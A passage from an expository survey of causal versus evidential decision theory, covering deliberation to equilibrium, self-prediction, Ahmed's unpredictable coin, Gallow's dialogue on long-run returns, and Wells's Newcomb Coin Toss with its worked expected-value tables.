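With a multiplier of 100 instead of 1,000, he overreacts. His confidence jumps from 10% to 87%, falls to 14%, and keeps swinging between about 15% and 85%. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that continuous adjustment is sure to reach equilibrium in Death in Damascus, while adjustment in separate steps may oscillate unless the steps shrink over time.

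In Newcomb's problem, the same process makes a causalist nearly certain that they will two-box and find an empty box. With the benefactor, it leads to Aleppo if the agent's starting confidence is above 7/24 and to Damascus if it is below. An agent that started at exactly 7/24 would stay there, but the slightest change in its confidence would move it towards one city or the other.

### What the agent should do at equilibrium

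Once the man thinks there is a 50% chance that he will go to each city, the two options have equal value. CDT then gives him no reason to prefer either city, so something else has to break the tie.

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), Joyce argues that an agent should process all the available evidence about what its acts are likely to cause before it chooses. Each time the man works out the values of his options, he learns something about what he is likely to do, and therefore about what is written in the book. On Joyce's view, he should choose only at equilibrium, when repeating the calculation would give him no new evidence, and he may then pick either city.

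Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person would be in equilibrium from the start, so the step-by-step process is only a device for finding that equilibrium. He treats acting with 50% confidence in each city as performing a 50–50 mixture of the two acts. Part of the appeal is that he counts foreseeable regret against an act, and a man who settled on Aleppo could foresee wishing he had stayed in Damascus. Joyce replies that it can be rational to do something one knows one will regret, since in some cases every option leads to regret. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively sides with Joyce and objects that in many cases the appeal to mixed decisions relies on miscalculated expected utilities.

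Armendt does not require the agent to reach equilibrium. On his view, CDT endorses whatever has the highest causal value by the agent's current beliefs, and the endorsement changes when the beliefs do. If the man runs out of time while Aleppo looks better, he should go to Aleppo. This allows for the time and effort that deliberation takes. Armendt also points out that finding the exact equilibrium can be very hard when the payoffs or reliabilities are uneven. An agent that recognises the pattern can skip the calculation and "just pick".

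He uses this account to answer a counterexample Andy Egan published in 2007. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but a brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it. Mary expects not to shoot, so she thinks she lacks the lesion and would hit him if she shot. CDT therefore recommends shooting. Egan finds this plainly irrational, because someone who shoots should expect to miss.

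Armendt replies that Egan takes advice suited to Mary's initial beliefs and judges it by the beliefs she has a moment later. Once she expects to shoot, she thinks she has the lesion, and CDT recommends holding fire. But if she then expects to hold fire, CDT again recommends shooting, and Egan gives no reason to stop at the point where she expects to shoot.

This shows that CDT does not require Mary to shoot, but it still permits her to shoot if she breaks the tie that way. Suppose that 80% of those who shoot miss, while only 20% of those who hold back would have missed. Mary is in equilibrium when she is 50% confident that she will shoot, and both options then have a causal value of 0. Yet people who shoot get −6 on average, while people who hold back get 0. Anyone who shares Egan's intuition will think CDT is wrong to treat the options as tied.

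More self-knowledge does not obviously help either. Huttegger used a model of deliberation, in the spirit of the tickle defence, to bring EDT and CDT into agreement about Newcomb's problem. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends this model to unstable problems and finds that it gives no firm answer in Death in Damascus. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends CDT in some related cases but calls the right response to pure instability an open problem.

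### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

The process assumes that the agent can assign a probability to each act while still choosing. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, whose slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction, deny that an agent can do this.

One of their arguments is that an agent's bets on its own choices don't reveal how probable it thinks those choices are. Philosophers often measure a person's confidence by the odds the person would accept. Suppose someone offers an agent, for $90, a ticket that pays $100 if the agent goes for a walk. An agent that doesn't much mind whether it walks can buy the ticket, go for a walk and gain $10, even if it thought a moment earlier that a walk was very unlikely. Its willingness to bet depends on what it can gain by acting. Spohn also argued that such probabilities would have no use, because an agent chooses by comparing what its options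 are worth.

Levi also worried about agents that are certain of their own rationality. If such an agent knows which act is best, it must give every other act a probability of zero. It then no longer regards those acts as things it might do, so it has nothing left to decide.

Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002, and Alan Hájek replied in 2016 in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. The betting argument is the easiest to resist. If offering a bet changes how likely an act is, the bet measures the agent's earlier confidence poorly, but the agent may still have had some. Rabinowicz concluded that neither the betting argument nor the charge of uselessness rules out self-prediction. The charge of uselessness looks weak in Death in Damascus, where the man's opinion about what he will do directly affects where he should expect Death to be.

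Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may believe what it likes about its immediate acts, because such a belief helps bring about the act and so supplies its own evidence. This fits the model of deliberation, in which the agent's confidence follows its evaluations rather than its past record.

Predicting one's *later* choices is less controversial. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect people have to account for how they are likely to go wrong, and that doing so need not mean evading responsibility. Levi and Spohn's claim covers only the choice the agent is making now.

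For a predicted agent, the dispute affects which returns it can calculate. In the 90% version of Death in Damascus, the probability that the book names Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8q. Rearranging gives

q = (P(book names Aleppo) − 0.1) / 0.8

So if the man has an exact opinion about the book, he is committed to an exact opinion about what he will do. If Levi and Spohn are right, he can have neither, so he can say only that the causal value of each city lies between $100 and $900, and he cannot begin deliberating to equilibrium. But two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because that difference does not depend on q. The agent can also still calculate V and test acts for ratifiability, provided it treats P(K | A) as basic and does not define it as a ratio with P(A) as the denominator.

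If Levi and Spohn are wrong, the agent can also forecast its return before it has decided, by averaging the expected returns on its acts, weighted by how likely it is to perform each one. In Newcomb's problem, someone who is 50% confident of one-boxing should forecast $500,500, which is also the status quo in Skyrms's model. In Death in Damascus the two figures differ: the man's status quo at equilibrium is $500, but his forecast return is only $100, because Death will probably be waiting wherever he goes.

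### A coin that Death cannot predict

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed used this gap to argue against CDT. The man may stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, and Death has almost certainly predicted his choice. He can instead pay a small fee, say $1, for a coin that decides for him. Death can foresee that he will buy the coin, but can predict how it lands no better than chance.

About half of the people who buy the coin survive, and almost no one else does. With life worth $1,000, buyers average $499 and the others next to nothing, so EDT recommends buying. CDT never does. Let x be the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo:

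U(Damascus) = $1,000x

U(Aleppo) = $1,000(1 − x)

U(coin) = $500 − $1 = $499

The causal values of the two cities always average $500, so at least one city is worth $500 or more. Whatever the man believes about Death, one of the cities has a higher causal value than the coin.

Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causalists would refuse the coin in practice. The usual reply to the why-ain'cha-rich argument, that two-boxers never had an opportunity to get the million, is also harder to use here. Death is always in exactly one city, so everyone who refuses the coin could survive by going to the other. They have the same opportunity as those who buy the coin, but almost always fail to take it.

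Lu objects in *On Dicing with Death* that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict nearly all human choices but not the coin, and that the intuition in favour of buying fades once we consider possible explanations. However, the case does not need an almost perfect predictor. In the version that Gallow discusses, the agent must drink from one of two vials, and a predictor that is right 60% of the time has poisoned the one it expects the agent to choose. The agent has a 40% chance of surviving if they choose unaided and a 50% chance if they follow the coin. That improvement is worth far more than a trivial fee, but CDT still forbids paying it.

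### Joyce's answer and two doubts about it

Joyce accepts that the agent should not pay to use the coin. On his view, it should deliberate until it is equally likely to choose each vial and certain not to use the coin. Each vial then looks 50% likely to contain the poison, so neither looks worse than the coin, and both are free. The agent should then "pick", his term for selecting between equally good options by a process that does not respond to their values.

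He suggests that people who want to pay are confusing two decisions. In the actual decision, the agent chooses between the left vial, the right vial and the coin. In the other, it first chooses whether to use the coin, and picks a vial later if it declines. CDT recommends paying in the second case, because the agent's first choice affects whether it makes the later pick, and such picks end in poison 60% of the time.

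Gallow finds the explanation hard to accept. In both decisions, the agent reasons and then lets a picking process biased towards the poison make the choice. He cannot see why the bias should matter when the picking follows a separate decision but not when it ends the present one. An agent that follows Joyce's advice has to regard picking as permissible while knowing that it should pay to prevent its future self from picking.

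*Dicing with death*, a post on Schwarz's blog, raises a different doubt about whether indecision is an equilibrium. Schwarz points out that the result depends on whether Death can predict how an undecided agent breaks the tie. The table gives approximate average payoffs for a causalist who stays undecided and for an agent who follows EDT, with life worth $1,000 and the coin costing $1.

| What Death can predict | Causalist | Evidentialist |
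|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
| The coin but not the tie-break | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

In Ahmed's case, the third row, an agent following CDT has no stable state of mind. While undecided, it can be certain that it will meet Death, so its indecision is worth nothing, not the $500 that Skyrms's average assigns to it. Going straight to either city or buying the coin then looks better than remaining undecided. But an agent sure of going to Aleppo would rather go to Damascus, and one sure of buying the coin would rather save the dollar and go straight to Aleppo.

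Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. He imagines that the agent must give up its arms to use the coin, which might still be worthwhile according to EDT. An agent confident that it would use the coin would think that Death's location had nothing to do with a prediction of which city it would choose. Going straight to Aleppo would then seem to offer the same chance of survival without losing its arms. An evidentialist will answer that anyone who acts on this thought will almost certainly find that Death has predicted it.

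Schwarz considers that decision theory might have nothing to recommend in such a case, or might need an extra rule for choosing among states that are not equilibria. If the rule ranks these states by how well an agent in each can expect to do, buying the coin comes out best. A causalist who adopted this rule could recommend the coin, but would then be ranking the two cities and the coin by their expected returns, as EDT does from the start.

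## How much does the agent's choice add to its own long run?

A causalist who refuses to rank acts by their expected returns may still think that choosing well is connected to making money. Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, thinks it would be drastic to deny any connection. She makes four proposals about what it is, and Erica, the one-boxer, persuades her to give up three.

The proposals build on the quantity CER(A | B), the average return that act A would earn in the long run that the agent would expect if it chose B:

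CER(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) · u(AK)

An agent that chooses B uses that choice to estimate how often each state will occur, and the formula averages A's payoffs weighted by those frequencies. This is the quantity written U(A | B) in the test for ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor, a one-boxer expects a long run in which one-boxing would average $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. For a two-boxer, the averages are $100,000 and $101,000.

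Erica judges each act by its return in its own long run, CER(A | A), so she compares $900,000 with $101,000. Chloe objects that there is simply more money in the one-boxer's long run. She wants to compare the two acts within a single long run, and first proposes that choosing A over B is irrational if and only if

CER(B | A) > CER(A | A)

This rules out any act that is not ratifiable, so only two-boxing passes.

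### The door game

Erica reminds Chloe of another game they played, in which they had to open either a black door or a white one. The predictor left $100 behind the door it predicted they would not open. Its predictions were 80% reliable for both doors.

Someone who always opens the black door should expect to find the money there in only 20% of rounds. So CER(black | black) is $20 and CER(white | black) is $80, which makes black irrational by Chloe's test. The game is symmetrical, so white is irrational too. Chloe could accept that the game has no rational choice, a view Gallow attributes to William Harper, but she would rather not.

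She remembers wavering between the doors until she was equally likely to open either, and this gives her a new idea. Perhaps one should evaluate strategies, which assign a probability to each act, instead of single acts. A strategy S would be irrational if and only if some other strategy S* did better in the long run that S leads one to expect:

CER(S* | S) > CER(S | S)

If Chloe opens each door half the time, the money should be behind each door half the time. By her calculation, every strategy then earns $50, so she can't do better by switching. This is true only of an even split. For example, someone who opens the black door 60% of the time should expect the money behind the white door in 56% of rounds, and would do better by always opening the white one.

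Erica points out that a person who opened each door half the time would really average $20. Chloe's $50 assumes that the door she opens has nothing to do with where the money is, but then the predictor would be right only half the time. Over 100 rounds, the two calculations compare as follows:

| | If her choices were independent of the forecasts | If the predictor is 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|
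| Opens black and finds $100 | 25 rounds | 10 rounds |
| Opens black and finds nothing | 25 rounds | 40 rounds |
| Opens white and finds $100 | 25 rounds | 10 rounds |
| Opens white and finds nothing | 25 rounds | 40 rounds |
| Average return | $50 | $20 |

Chloe wonders whether the predictor might foresee only her strategy and not the door she picks. Erica answers that they were told the predictor was 80% reliable about the door itself. The producers had banned coins and dice, so whatever settled the choice was in Chloe's brain, which the predictor had scanned.

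### Only one strategy fits the agent's long run

Chloe could not have corrected her calculation by giving the other strategies an 80% reliable predictor too. Let b be the probability that a player opens the black door and k the proportion of rounds in which the money is behind it. At 80% reliability,

k = 0.2b + 0.8(1 − b), so b = (0.8 − k) / 0.6

If k is 50%, then b must be 50%. A different strategy is compatible with Chloe's long run only if the predictor is not 80% reliable about whoever follows it. Someone who always opened the black door, for example, would find the money there half the time, so the predictor would be wrong about them half the time.

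Erica concludes that the attempt to equalise opportunities was confused from the start, because it compares a predictable player with an unpredictable one. Newcomb's problem involves the same comparison. The $100,000 that one-boxing would earn in the two-boxer's long run is the return of a one-boxer who finds a full box in only 10% of rounds, so the predictor is wrong about this player 90% of the time. A causalist doesn't need this imaginary player to defend two-boxing, because two-boxing earns more whether the box is full or empty. In the door game, neither door is better in both states, so the comparison depends on how often each state occurs.

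Once Chloe takes the predictor's reliability into account, every strategy fails her test. For example, opening each door half the time earns $20, but always opening the black door would earn $50 in the same long run.

She then tries to make the comparison fair by treating herself as unpredictable as well. She replaces CER with an "unpredictable expected return":

UER(S* | S) = Σ P(K | S) · Σ P(A | S*) · u(AK)

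The first sum runs over states and the second over acts. The probability of each act depends only on the strategy, so the formula leaves out any link between what the player does and what the predictor forecast. A strategy is now irrational if and only if some other strategy has a higher UER in the long run that the first strategy leads one to expect. In a choice between two acts, the strategies that are not irrational are exactly the equilibria of Skyrms's model of deliberation.

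Opening each door half the time passes this test. But Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, doubts that an equilibrium tells an agent what to do. The agent may be unable to randomise, and then deliberation leaves it with a degree of confidence about what it will do rather than a decision. A defender can reply that deciding is forming a belief that makes itself true. Podgorski notes that Joyce holds this view, but thinks it commits one to more than one would like.

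### The envelope game

Erica's objection to the new proposal is about money. In a third game, they had to choose between two envelopes, X and Y. Y always contained $20. X contained $100 if the predictor forecast Y and nothing if it forecast X. The predictor was 90% reliable for both envelopes.

If x is Chloe's probability of taking X, then the probability that X contains the $100 is

0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.8x

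The two envelopes look equally good to her when $100 × (0.9 − 0.8x) = $20, which gives x = 7/8. In that long run, X contains the money in 20% of rounds, and every strategy has a UER of $20. Under her proposal, she may therefore take X seven times out of eight.

But X contains the money in only 10% of the rounds in which she takes it, so her true average return is

(7/8 × $10) + (1/8 × $20) = $11.25

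Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. When she asks why Chloe isn't rich, Chloe first answers that she did as well as anybody could have done in her own long run. Erica points out that this is false, because Y contained $20 in every round and Chloe could have taken it. Chloe did as well as anybody could have against a predictor that was bad at forecasting their choices, but she knew this predictor was good at it, so she concedes.

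### Wealth created and wealth held

Her last proposal gives up the search for a single long run in which to compare two players. Erica may judge each act in its own long run, but Chloe thinks she should count only the money that the choice brings in, and not the money that was there already. For two acts, A and B, the loss from choosing A is

CL(A) = CER(B | A) − CER(A | A)

This is how much more the agent would have made in its own long run by choosing B. Choosing A is irrational if and only if CL(A) is greater than CL(B). The wealth that A creates is the same figure with the sign reversed:

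−CL(A) = Σ P(K | A) · [u(AK) − u(BK)]

The bracket compares the two acts in the same state, so money the agent would receive either way cancels out. How often each state occurs still depends on the act, as in EDT.

| Game | Choice | Average return | What the other choice would have earned | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| | Two-box | $101,000 | $100,000 | +$1,000 |
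| Doors | Black | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| | White | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelopes | X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| | Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Two-boxing is now the only rational choice in Newcomb's problem. Either door is permissible, because the $60 loss is unavoidable and Chloe thinks people should be forgiven for such losses. In the envelope game, she has to take X.

Erica asks why anyone should care about wealth created in this sense rather than total wealth. Chloe compares this to judging an investor who inherited a fortune. We want to know how much their investments added to the fortune, not just how large it is.

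Erica then suggests measuring how much each player's fortune changed, which would credit her with $1,000,000 and Chloe with $1,000. Chloe answers with a version of the game in which the predictor deposits any million in the player's bank account the day before the choice. The player cannot check the account and either takes or leaves the $1,000. One-boxing would not change Erica's fortune in this version, though she agrees that the two versions are alike in every relevant respect. Chloe concludes that one should compare a player's fortune with what it would have been if they had chosen otherwise, not with what it was before they chose.

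### Ten dollars against twenty

Erica still thinks it is silly to recommend X, which leaves Chloe with $10 a round when Erica has $20. Chloe replies that circumstances can leave rational people poor, and she turns the old taunt around by asking, "if you're so smart, why'd you lose so much money?" Someone who takes X could have collected at most $20 a round and misses out on $10 of it, while someone who takes Y could have collected $90 and misses out on $70.

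Erica answers that in Newcomb's problem she lost the thousand in order to get the million. Chloe points out that a player's choices don't affect later forecasts, so the predictor could have made all of them before the first round. The millions behind the one-boxer's high long-run returns were therefore already in place. Neither persuades the other. Erica agrees that leaving the thousand did not cause the million to be there, but she still thinks she deserves credit for the million because leaving the thousand was evidence that it was there.

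Chloe's defence is weaker in the envelope game than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer with $1,000 can say that she would have been poorer if she had one-boxed. Someone who takes X knows that she would have had $10 more a round by taking Y, and can say only that people who take Y miss out on more. The difference in returns can also be much larger than $10. If Y contains $s, someone who takes X misses out on $(s − 10) and someone who takes Y misses out on $(90 − s), so Chloe's rule recommends X whenever s is below 50. If Y contains $49, people who follow her rule average $10 a round when they could be certain of $49.

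Wedgwood defends a rule in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* that gives the same verdicts as Chloe's whenever there are two options. The title refers to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Frodo wishes he lived in better times, and Gandalf tells him that they only have to decide how to use the time they have. Wedgwood infers that an agent should compare its options within each state and never compare a good state with a bad one. An option's "comparative value" in a state is its value relative to the alternatives in that state. Wedgwood recommends the option with the highest expected comparative value, weighting each state K by P(K | A).

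Wedgwood applies his rule to Egan's Psychopath Button. Pressing the button kills all psychopaths, which is worth 10 to the agent if it is not a psychopath and −100 if it is. Not pressing is worth 0. The agent is virtually certain that it is a psychopath if it presses and that it is not one if it refrains. If the agent expects not to press, then under ordinary CDT it should press. Under Wedgwood's rule it should refrain, because pressing loses 100 compared with the alternative and refraining loses only 10.

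In both the button case and the envelope game, one option is safe and the other usually turns out badly for the people who choose it. EDT recommends the safe option in both. Wedgwood's rule recommends it only for the button, where the risky option could lose far more than it could gain. In the envelope game, X could gain $80 and lose only $20. In Egan's shooting case, with the figures used earlier, the possible gain and loss are equal. Shooting and holding fire each lose 6, so the rule does not support Egan's judgement that only shooting is irrational.

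Wedgwood has an example of his own in which his followers end up poorer. An agent must take one of two boxes:

| | Forecast: Left | Forecast: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $100 | $1,000 |
| Take Right | $120 | $500 |

With a near-perfect predictor, people who take Left get $100 and people who take Right get $500. Wedgwood recommends Left because Left loses only $20, while Right loses $500. He finds this recommendation acceptable, but reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed.

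For someone who already thinks that one-boxers deserve no credit for the million, these results are worth accepting to get a rule that handles both Newcomb's problem and the Psychopath Button. No one else will be persuaded, because the rule subtracts whatever money the agent would have had anyway, which is the step Erica and Chloe disagree about.

### Four kinds of causal theory

In 1981 Lewis thought that the existing versions of CDT differed only in emphasis and formulation. Weatherson thinks that this is no longer true, if it ever was. He describes an abstract choice in which a near-perfect predictor has forecast either Up or Down:

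| | Forecast: Up | Forecast: Down |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Up | a | b |
| Choose Down | c | d |

Weatherson counts a theory as causal only if it recommends Up whenever a > c, b > d and the choice does not influence the forecast. This condition requires two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it leaves open what to do when a > c and d > b, where each act is better than the other if the predictor forecast it. Causal decision theorists have given four different answers for such cases.

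Podgorski describes a case in which they differ. If the predictor forecast that the agent would take box A, it put $10,000 in A. If it forecast B, it put $1,000 in B and had already paid $1,000,000 into the agent's bank account the day before. So a is $10,000, b is $1,000,000, c is nothing, and d is $1,001,000.

| Who gives the answer, according to Weatherson | What decides the choice | Which box to take |
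|---|---|---|
| Frank Arntzenius, Johan Gustafsson | Whether a or d is larger, as in EDT | B |
| Ralph Wedgwood, Dmitri Gallow, Abelard Podgorski, David Barnett | Whether a + b or c + d is larger | A |
| Jack Spencer, Melissa Fusco | Nothing: both acts are permissible | Either |
| James Joyce | How likely the agent thought each act was when it began to deliberate | A if it was more than 1/11 confident of taking A, B if less |

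People who take B end up with $1,001,000, and people who take A end up with $10,000. Arntzenius and Gustafsson therefore favor B here, though as causalists they favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where people who do so end up poorer.

Chloe's last proposal belongs in the second row. Taking A creates $10,000 of wealth and taking B creates $1,000, because the money in the bank does not count toward either. Podgorski defends this verdict. He finds it hard to see why B should be the only permissible choice unless agents ought to give themselves good news about things they cannot control. He also mentions someone who finds both choices rational, and says his view could allow for this by comparing losses only when neither act would look best to an agent who had chosen it.

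In the second row, a + b is twice the causal value of Up for an agent that thinks it equally likely to choose either act, and c + d is twice the causal value of Down for the same agent. So in any choice between two acts, Chloe's last proposal gives the same recommendation that ordinary CDT would give this undecided agent. Unlike ordinary CDT, its recommendation doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do.

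### More than two options

This equivalence fails when there are more than two acts. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, imagines that a fairy godmother has left cake in the city where she forecast the agent would go. She is right 90% of the time about people who go to Damascus and 60% of the time about people who go to Aleppo. If the agent thinks itself equally likely to go to either city, CDT recommends Damascus. But if five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and one leads to Damascus, and the agent thinks itself equally likely to take each of the six, CDT recommends Aleppo. Gallow thinks such duplicate options should make no difference.

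Philosophers in the second group disagree about how to extend their rule to choices with more options. Wedgwood's first idea is to compare each option with the average value of all the options in the same state. He recognizes that this would give weight to absurd options, such as giving all one's money to a politician one despises. In his example with Left and Right, enough dreadful options would reduce the average to about −$100,000 in both states. Subtracting nearly the same figure from every return would leave the ranking by expected return unchanged, so his rule would agree with EDT and recommend Right. Podgorski adds that averaging can require an agent to choose an option that is worse than another in every state.

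Barnett compares options only in pairs, so the resulting preferences can form a cycle. Gallow illustrates this with three boxes, P, Q and R, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two boxes. If it predicted that the agent would choose P, it put $50 in R. If it predicted Q, it put $150 in P, and if it predicted R, it put $100 in Q. It left the other two boxes empty.

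| Comparison | Loss from the first box | Loss from the second box | Advantage of the first box |
|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | −$5 | $110 | $115 |
| Q against R | −$5 | $75 | $80 |
| R against P | $10 | $25 | $15 |

An agent following Barnett's rule therefore prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Gallow thinks such preferences are irrational. Adapting a voting method, he accepts the preferences from strongest to weakest and drops any that would complete a circle. This drops the $15 preference for R over P, so P ranks first. P also has the highest expected return, at $15 compared with $10 for Q and $5 for R.

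Gallow's theory also recommends buying the coin that Death cannot predict, which ordinary CDT never does. Suppose survival is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1. Someone who buys the coin loses $1 on average by not going straight to one of the cities. Someone who goes straight to either city almost certainly meets Death, and loses about $499 on average by not buying the coin. In this case, the choice that creates more wealth also leaves the agent with more.

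The theory can also recommend an act that is worse than another in every state. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells describe a game in which an agent points at a white or a black box and gets what is inside. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects the agent not to choose. It is always right about people who point with their left hand, but no better than chance about those who use their right. Using the right hand also costs a small fee, so pointing at a box with the left hand always pays slightly more than pointing at the same box with the right. But people who use their left hand get nothing, while people who use their right average about $50 before the fee, so the theory recommends using the right hand.

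Gallow recommends paying the fee, as do Spencer and Wells. Causalists usually defend two-boxing by arguing that it pays more in every state, but Gallow cannot treat that as a universal rule. He can still say that paying more in every state is always a reason to prefer an act, and that nothing outweighs this reason in Newcomb's problem.

A further drawback of stable decision theories is that, given two modest assumptions, none can satisfy a causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Gallow proves this in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*. He calls a theory stable if it ranks acts using only their values in each state and the probabilities P(K | A), so its advice does not change as the agent makes up its mind. His own theory and EDT are both stable.

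The principle concerns possibilities that the agent's act cannot influence. Suppose someone offers a bet on whether the world will end tonight. If it ends, nobody will collect, so accepting and refusing are equally good in that case. According to the principle, the agent can ignore that case and choose as if the world will survive. Ordinary CDT satisfies the principle but is not stable.

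## Are there fair games in which evidentialists end up poorer?

Two-boxers excuse their lower returns by saying that the predictor gave one-boxers better opportunities. Anyone who uses this excuse should accept that higher returns are evidence of better choices when opportunities are equal. In Wells's example, a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box if it lands heads, or an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. Someone who buys the box for $3,000 every month loses an average of $2,000 a month, while someone who takes it for free gains an average of $1,000.

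EDT and CDT both recommend taking this box for free. Wells looks for a game in which the theories disagree even though a fair coin toss still determines the box's contents.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells's game adds a predictor, a light and a fee:

1. The distributor fills the box by tossing a fair coin, as before.
2. The predictor forecasts whether the player will buy the box, and sets the light as shown in the table below.
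3. The player either looks at the light, which costs nothing, or pays $2,000 to choose without looking.
4. The player buys the box for $3,000 or takes it for free.

| | Forecast: buy | Forecast: take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | On or off, by a coin toss | On |
| Invoice in the box | Off | On or off, by a coin toss |

Whatever the light shows, a player who buys the box ends up $3,000 poorer than if she had taken the same box for free. A causalist therefore takes it for free. She can foresee this at step 3, so she has no reason to pay the fee.

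An evidentialist treats her own act as evidence of the forecast. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If the forecast was that she would buy, the box must contain a cheque, because with an invoice the light would be off. If the forecast was that she would take the box for free, the light would be on for every cheque and half of the invoices, so the chance of a cheque is 2/3. If the light is off, the chance of a cheque is 1/3 if she buys and zero if she doesn't. Whether the light is on or off, buying raises the chance of a cheque by 1/3. The difference between a cheque and an invoice is $10,000, so this is worth about $3,333 to her, which is more than the price of the box.

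Wells's appendix repeats the calculation for a predictor that is 99% reliable. The light is on 25% of the time after a forecast of buying and 75% of the time after a forecast of taking the box for free. For someone who buys after seeing the light on,

P(light on | buy) = 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.255

P(cheque and light on | buy) = 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.2525

P(cheque | buy, light on) = 0.2525 / 0.255 ≈ 0.990

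Her expected return is therefore about 0.990 × $3,000 − 0.010 × $7,000, or $2,902 using the unrounded probabilities. The other cases work the same way.

| What the player sees | Act | How often people who act this way see it | Chance of a cheque | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | Buy | 25.5% | 99.0% | $2,902 |
| | Take for free | 74.5% | 66.8% | $2,678 |
| Light off | Buy | 74.5% | 33.2% | −$3,678 |
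| | Take for free | 25.5% | 1.0% | −$3,902 |
| Has not looked | Buy | – | 50% | −$2,000 |
| | Take for free | – | 50% | $1,000 |

Once an evidentialist has looked, she prefers buying by about $224, whatever she saw. Before looking, she prefers taking the box for free, by $3,000. This is Simpson's paradox again, because buyers do better whether the light is on or off but worse overall. Most buyers see the light off, while most of those who take the box for free see it on.

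Wells's evidentialist, Eva, is reflective, so she foresees that she would buy the box if she looked. She expects to lose an average of $2,000 if she looks, and $1,000 if she pays the fee and then takes the box for free. So she pays, and over many rounds she loses an average of $1,000 a round. Casey, the reflective causalist, looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000 a round.

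At these prices, Eva buys after looking only if buying raises the chance of a cheque by more than 30 percentage points, which requires a predictor that is about 96.8% reliable. At 90% the rise is only about 24 points, so she would take the box for free under either light and not pay the fee to avoid looking. If the box cost $2,000, the result would hold even with a 90% reliable predictor, because Eva would buy the box after looking and would pay any fee below $2,000 to avoid looking.

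Wells concludes that the best explanation of Casey's higher returns is that CDT gives rational advice here and EDT does not. This is compatible with Lewis's proof about advance rewards, because neither choice earns an advance reward in this game. Half of Eva's boxes and half of Casey's contain a cheque.

### Paying to avoid information

It seems strange to pay not to see a light that would reveal something about the box. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, making a free observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof by comparing it to taxation. A government that picks the best tax regime for each state will do at least as well, in total, as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country. An agent that picks the best act for each possible observation should likewise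 do at least as well as one that picks an act without looking.

The comparison fails for Eva because her act is evidence about which light she will see. Her situation is like one where the regime that is best in each state also comes with a larger share of people living in the poorer state.

Refusing free evidence can be rational. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring positions. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. If it is at an even number, she becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it is even. Without looking she would decline both, but after looking she would always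 buy the losing one. If she knows this in advance, she should not look.

The clock example shows that avoiding information isn't a sure sign of a bad decision theory. It doesn't excuse Eva, because she can see clearly whether the light is on. Her problem is that if she follows EDT, she will respond to what she sees differently from how she would now want to respond.

Paying to avoid information does not always leave evidentialists poorer than causalists. In Wells's Viewcomb, a player facing Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay to choose without looking. An evidentialist who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, and can expect $101,000 if the predictor is 90% reliable. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box and can expect $900,000. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking, and at any lower fee she would still be richer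 on average than a causalist. Wells does not count her wealth in EDT's favour, because the predictor gives her better opportunities. Unequal opportunities can't explain the difference in wealth in Newcomb Coin Toss, because that game uses a fair coin.

### Would it help to be able to bind oneself?

Eva would do as well as Casey if she could commit herself from the start to keeping the fee and taking the box for free. An evidentialist might therefore blame Eva's losses on her inability to bind herself. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory this way in 2004, using cases with infinitely many choices. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose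 10 units. Each piece is worth having whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the idea behind this defence the Binding Principle. According to the principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

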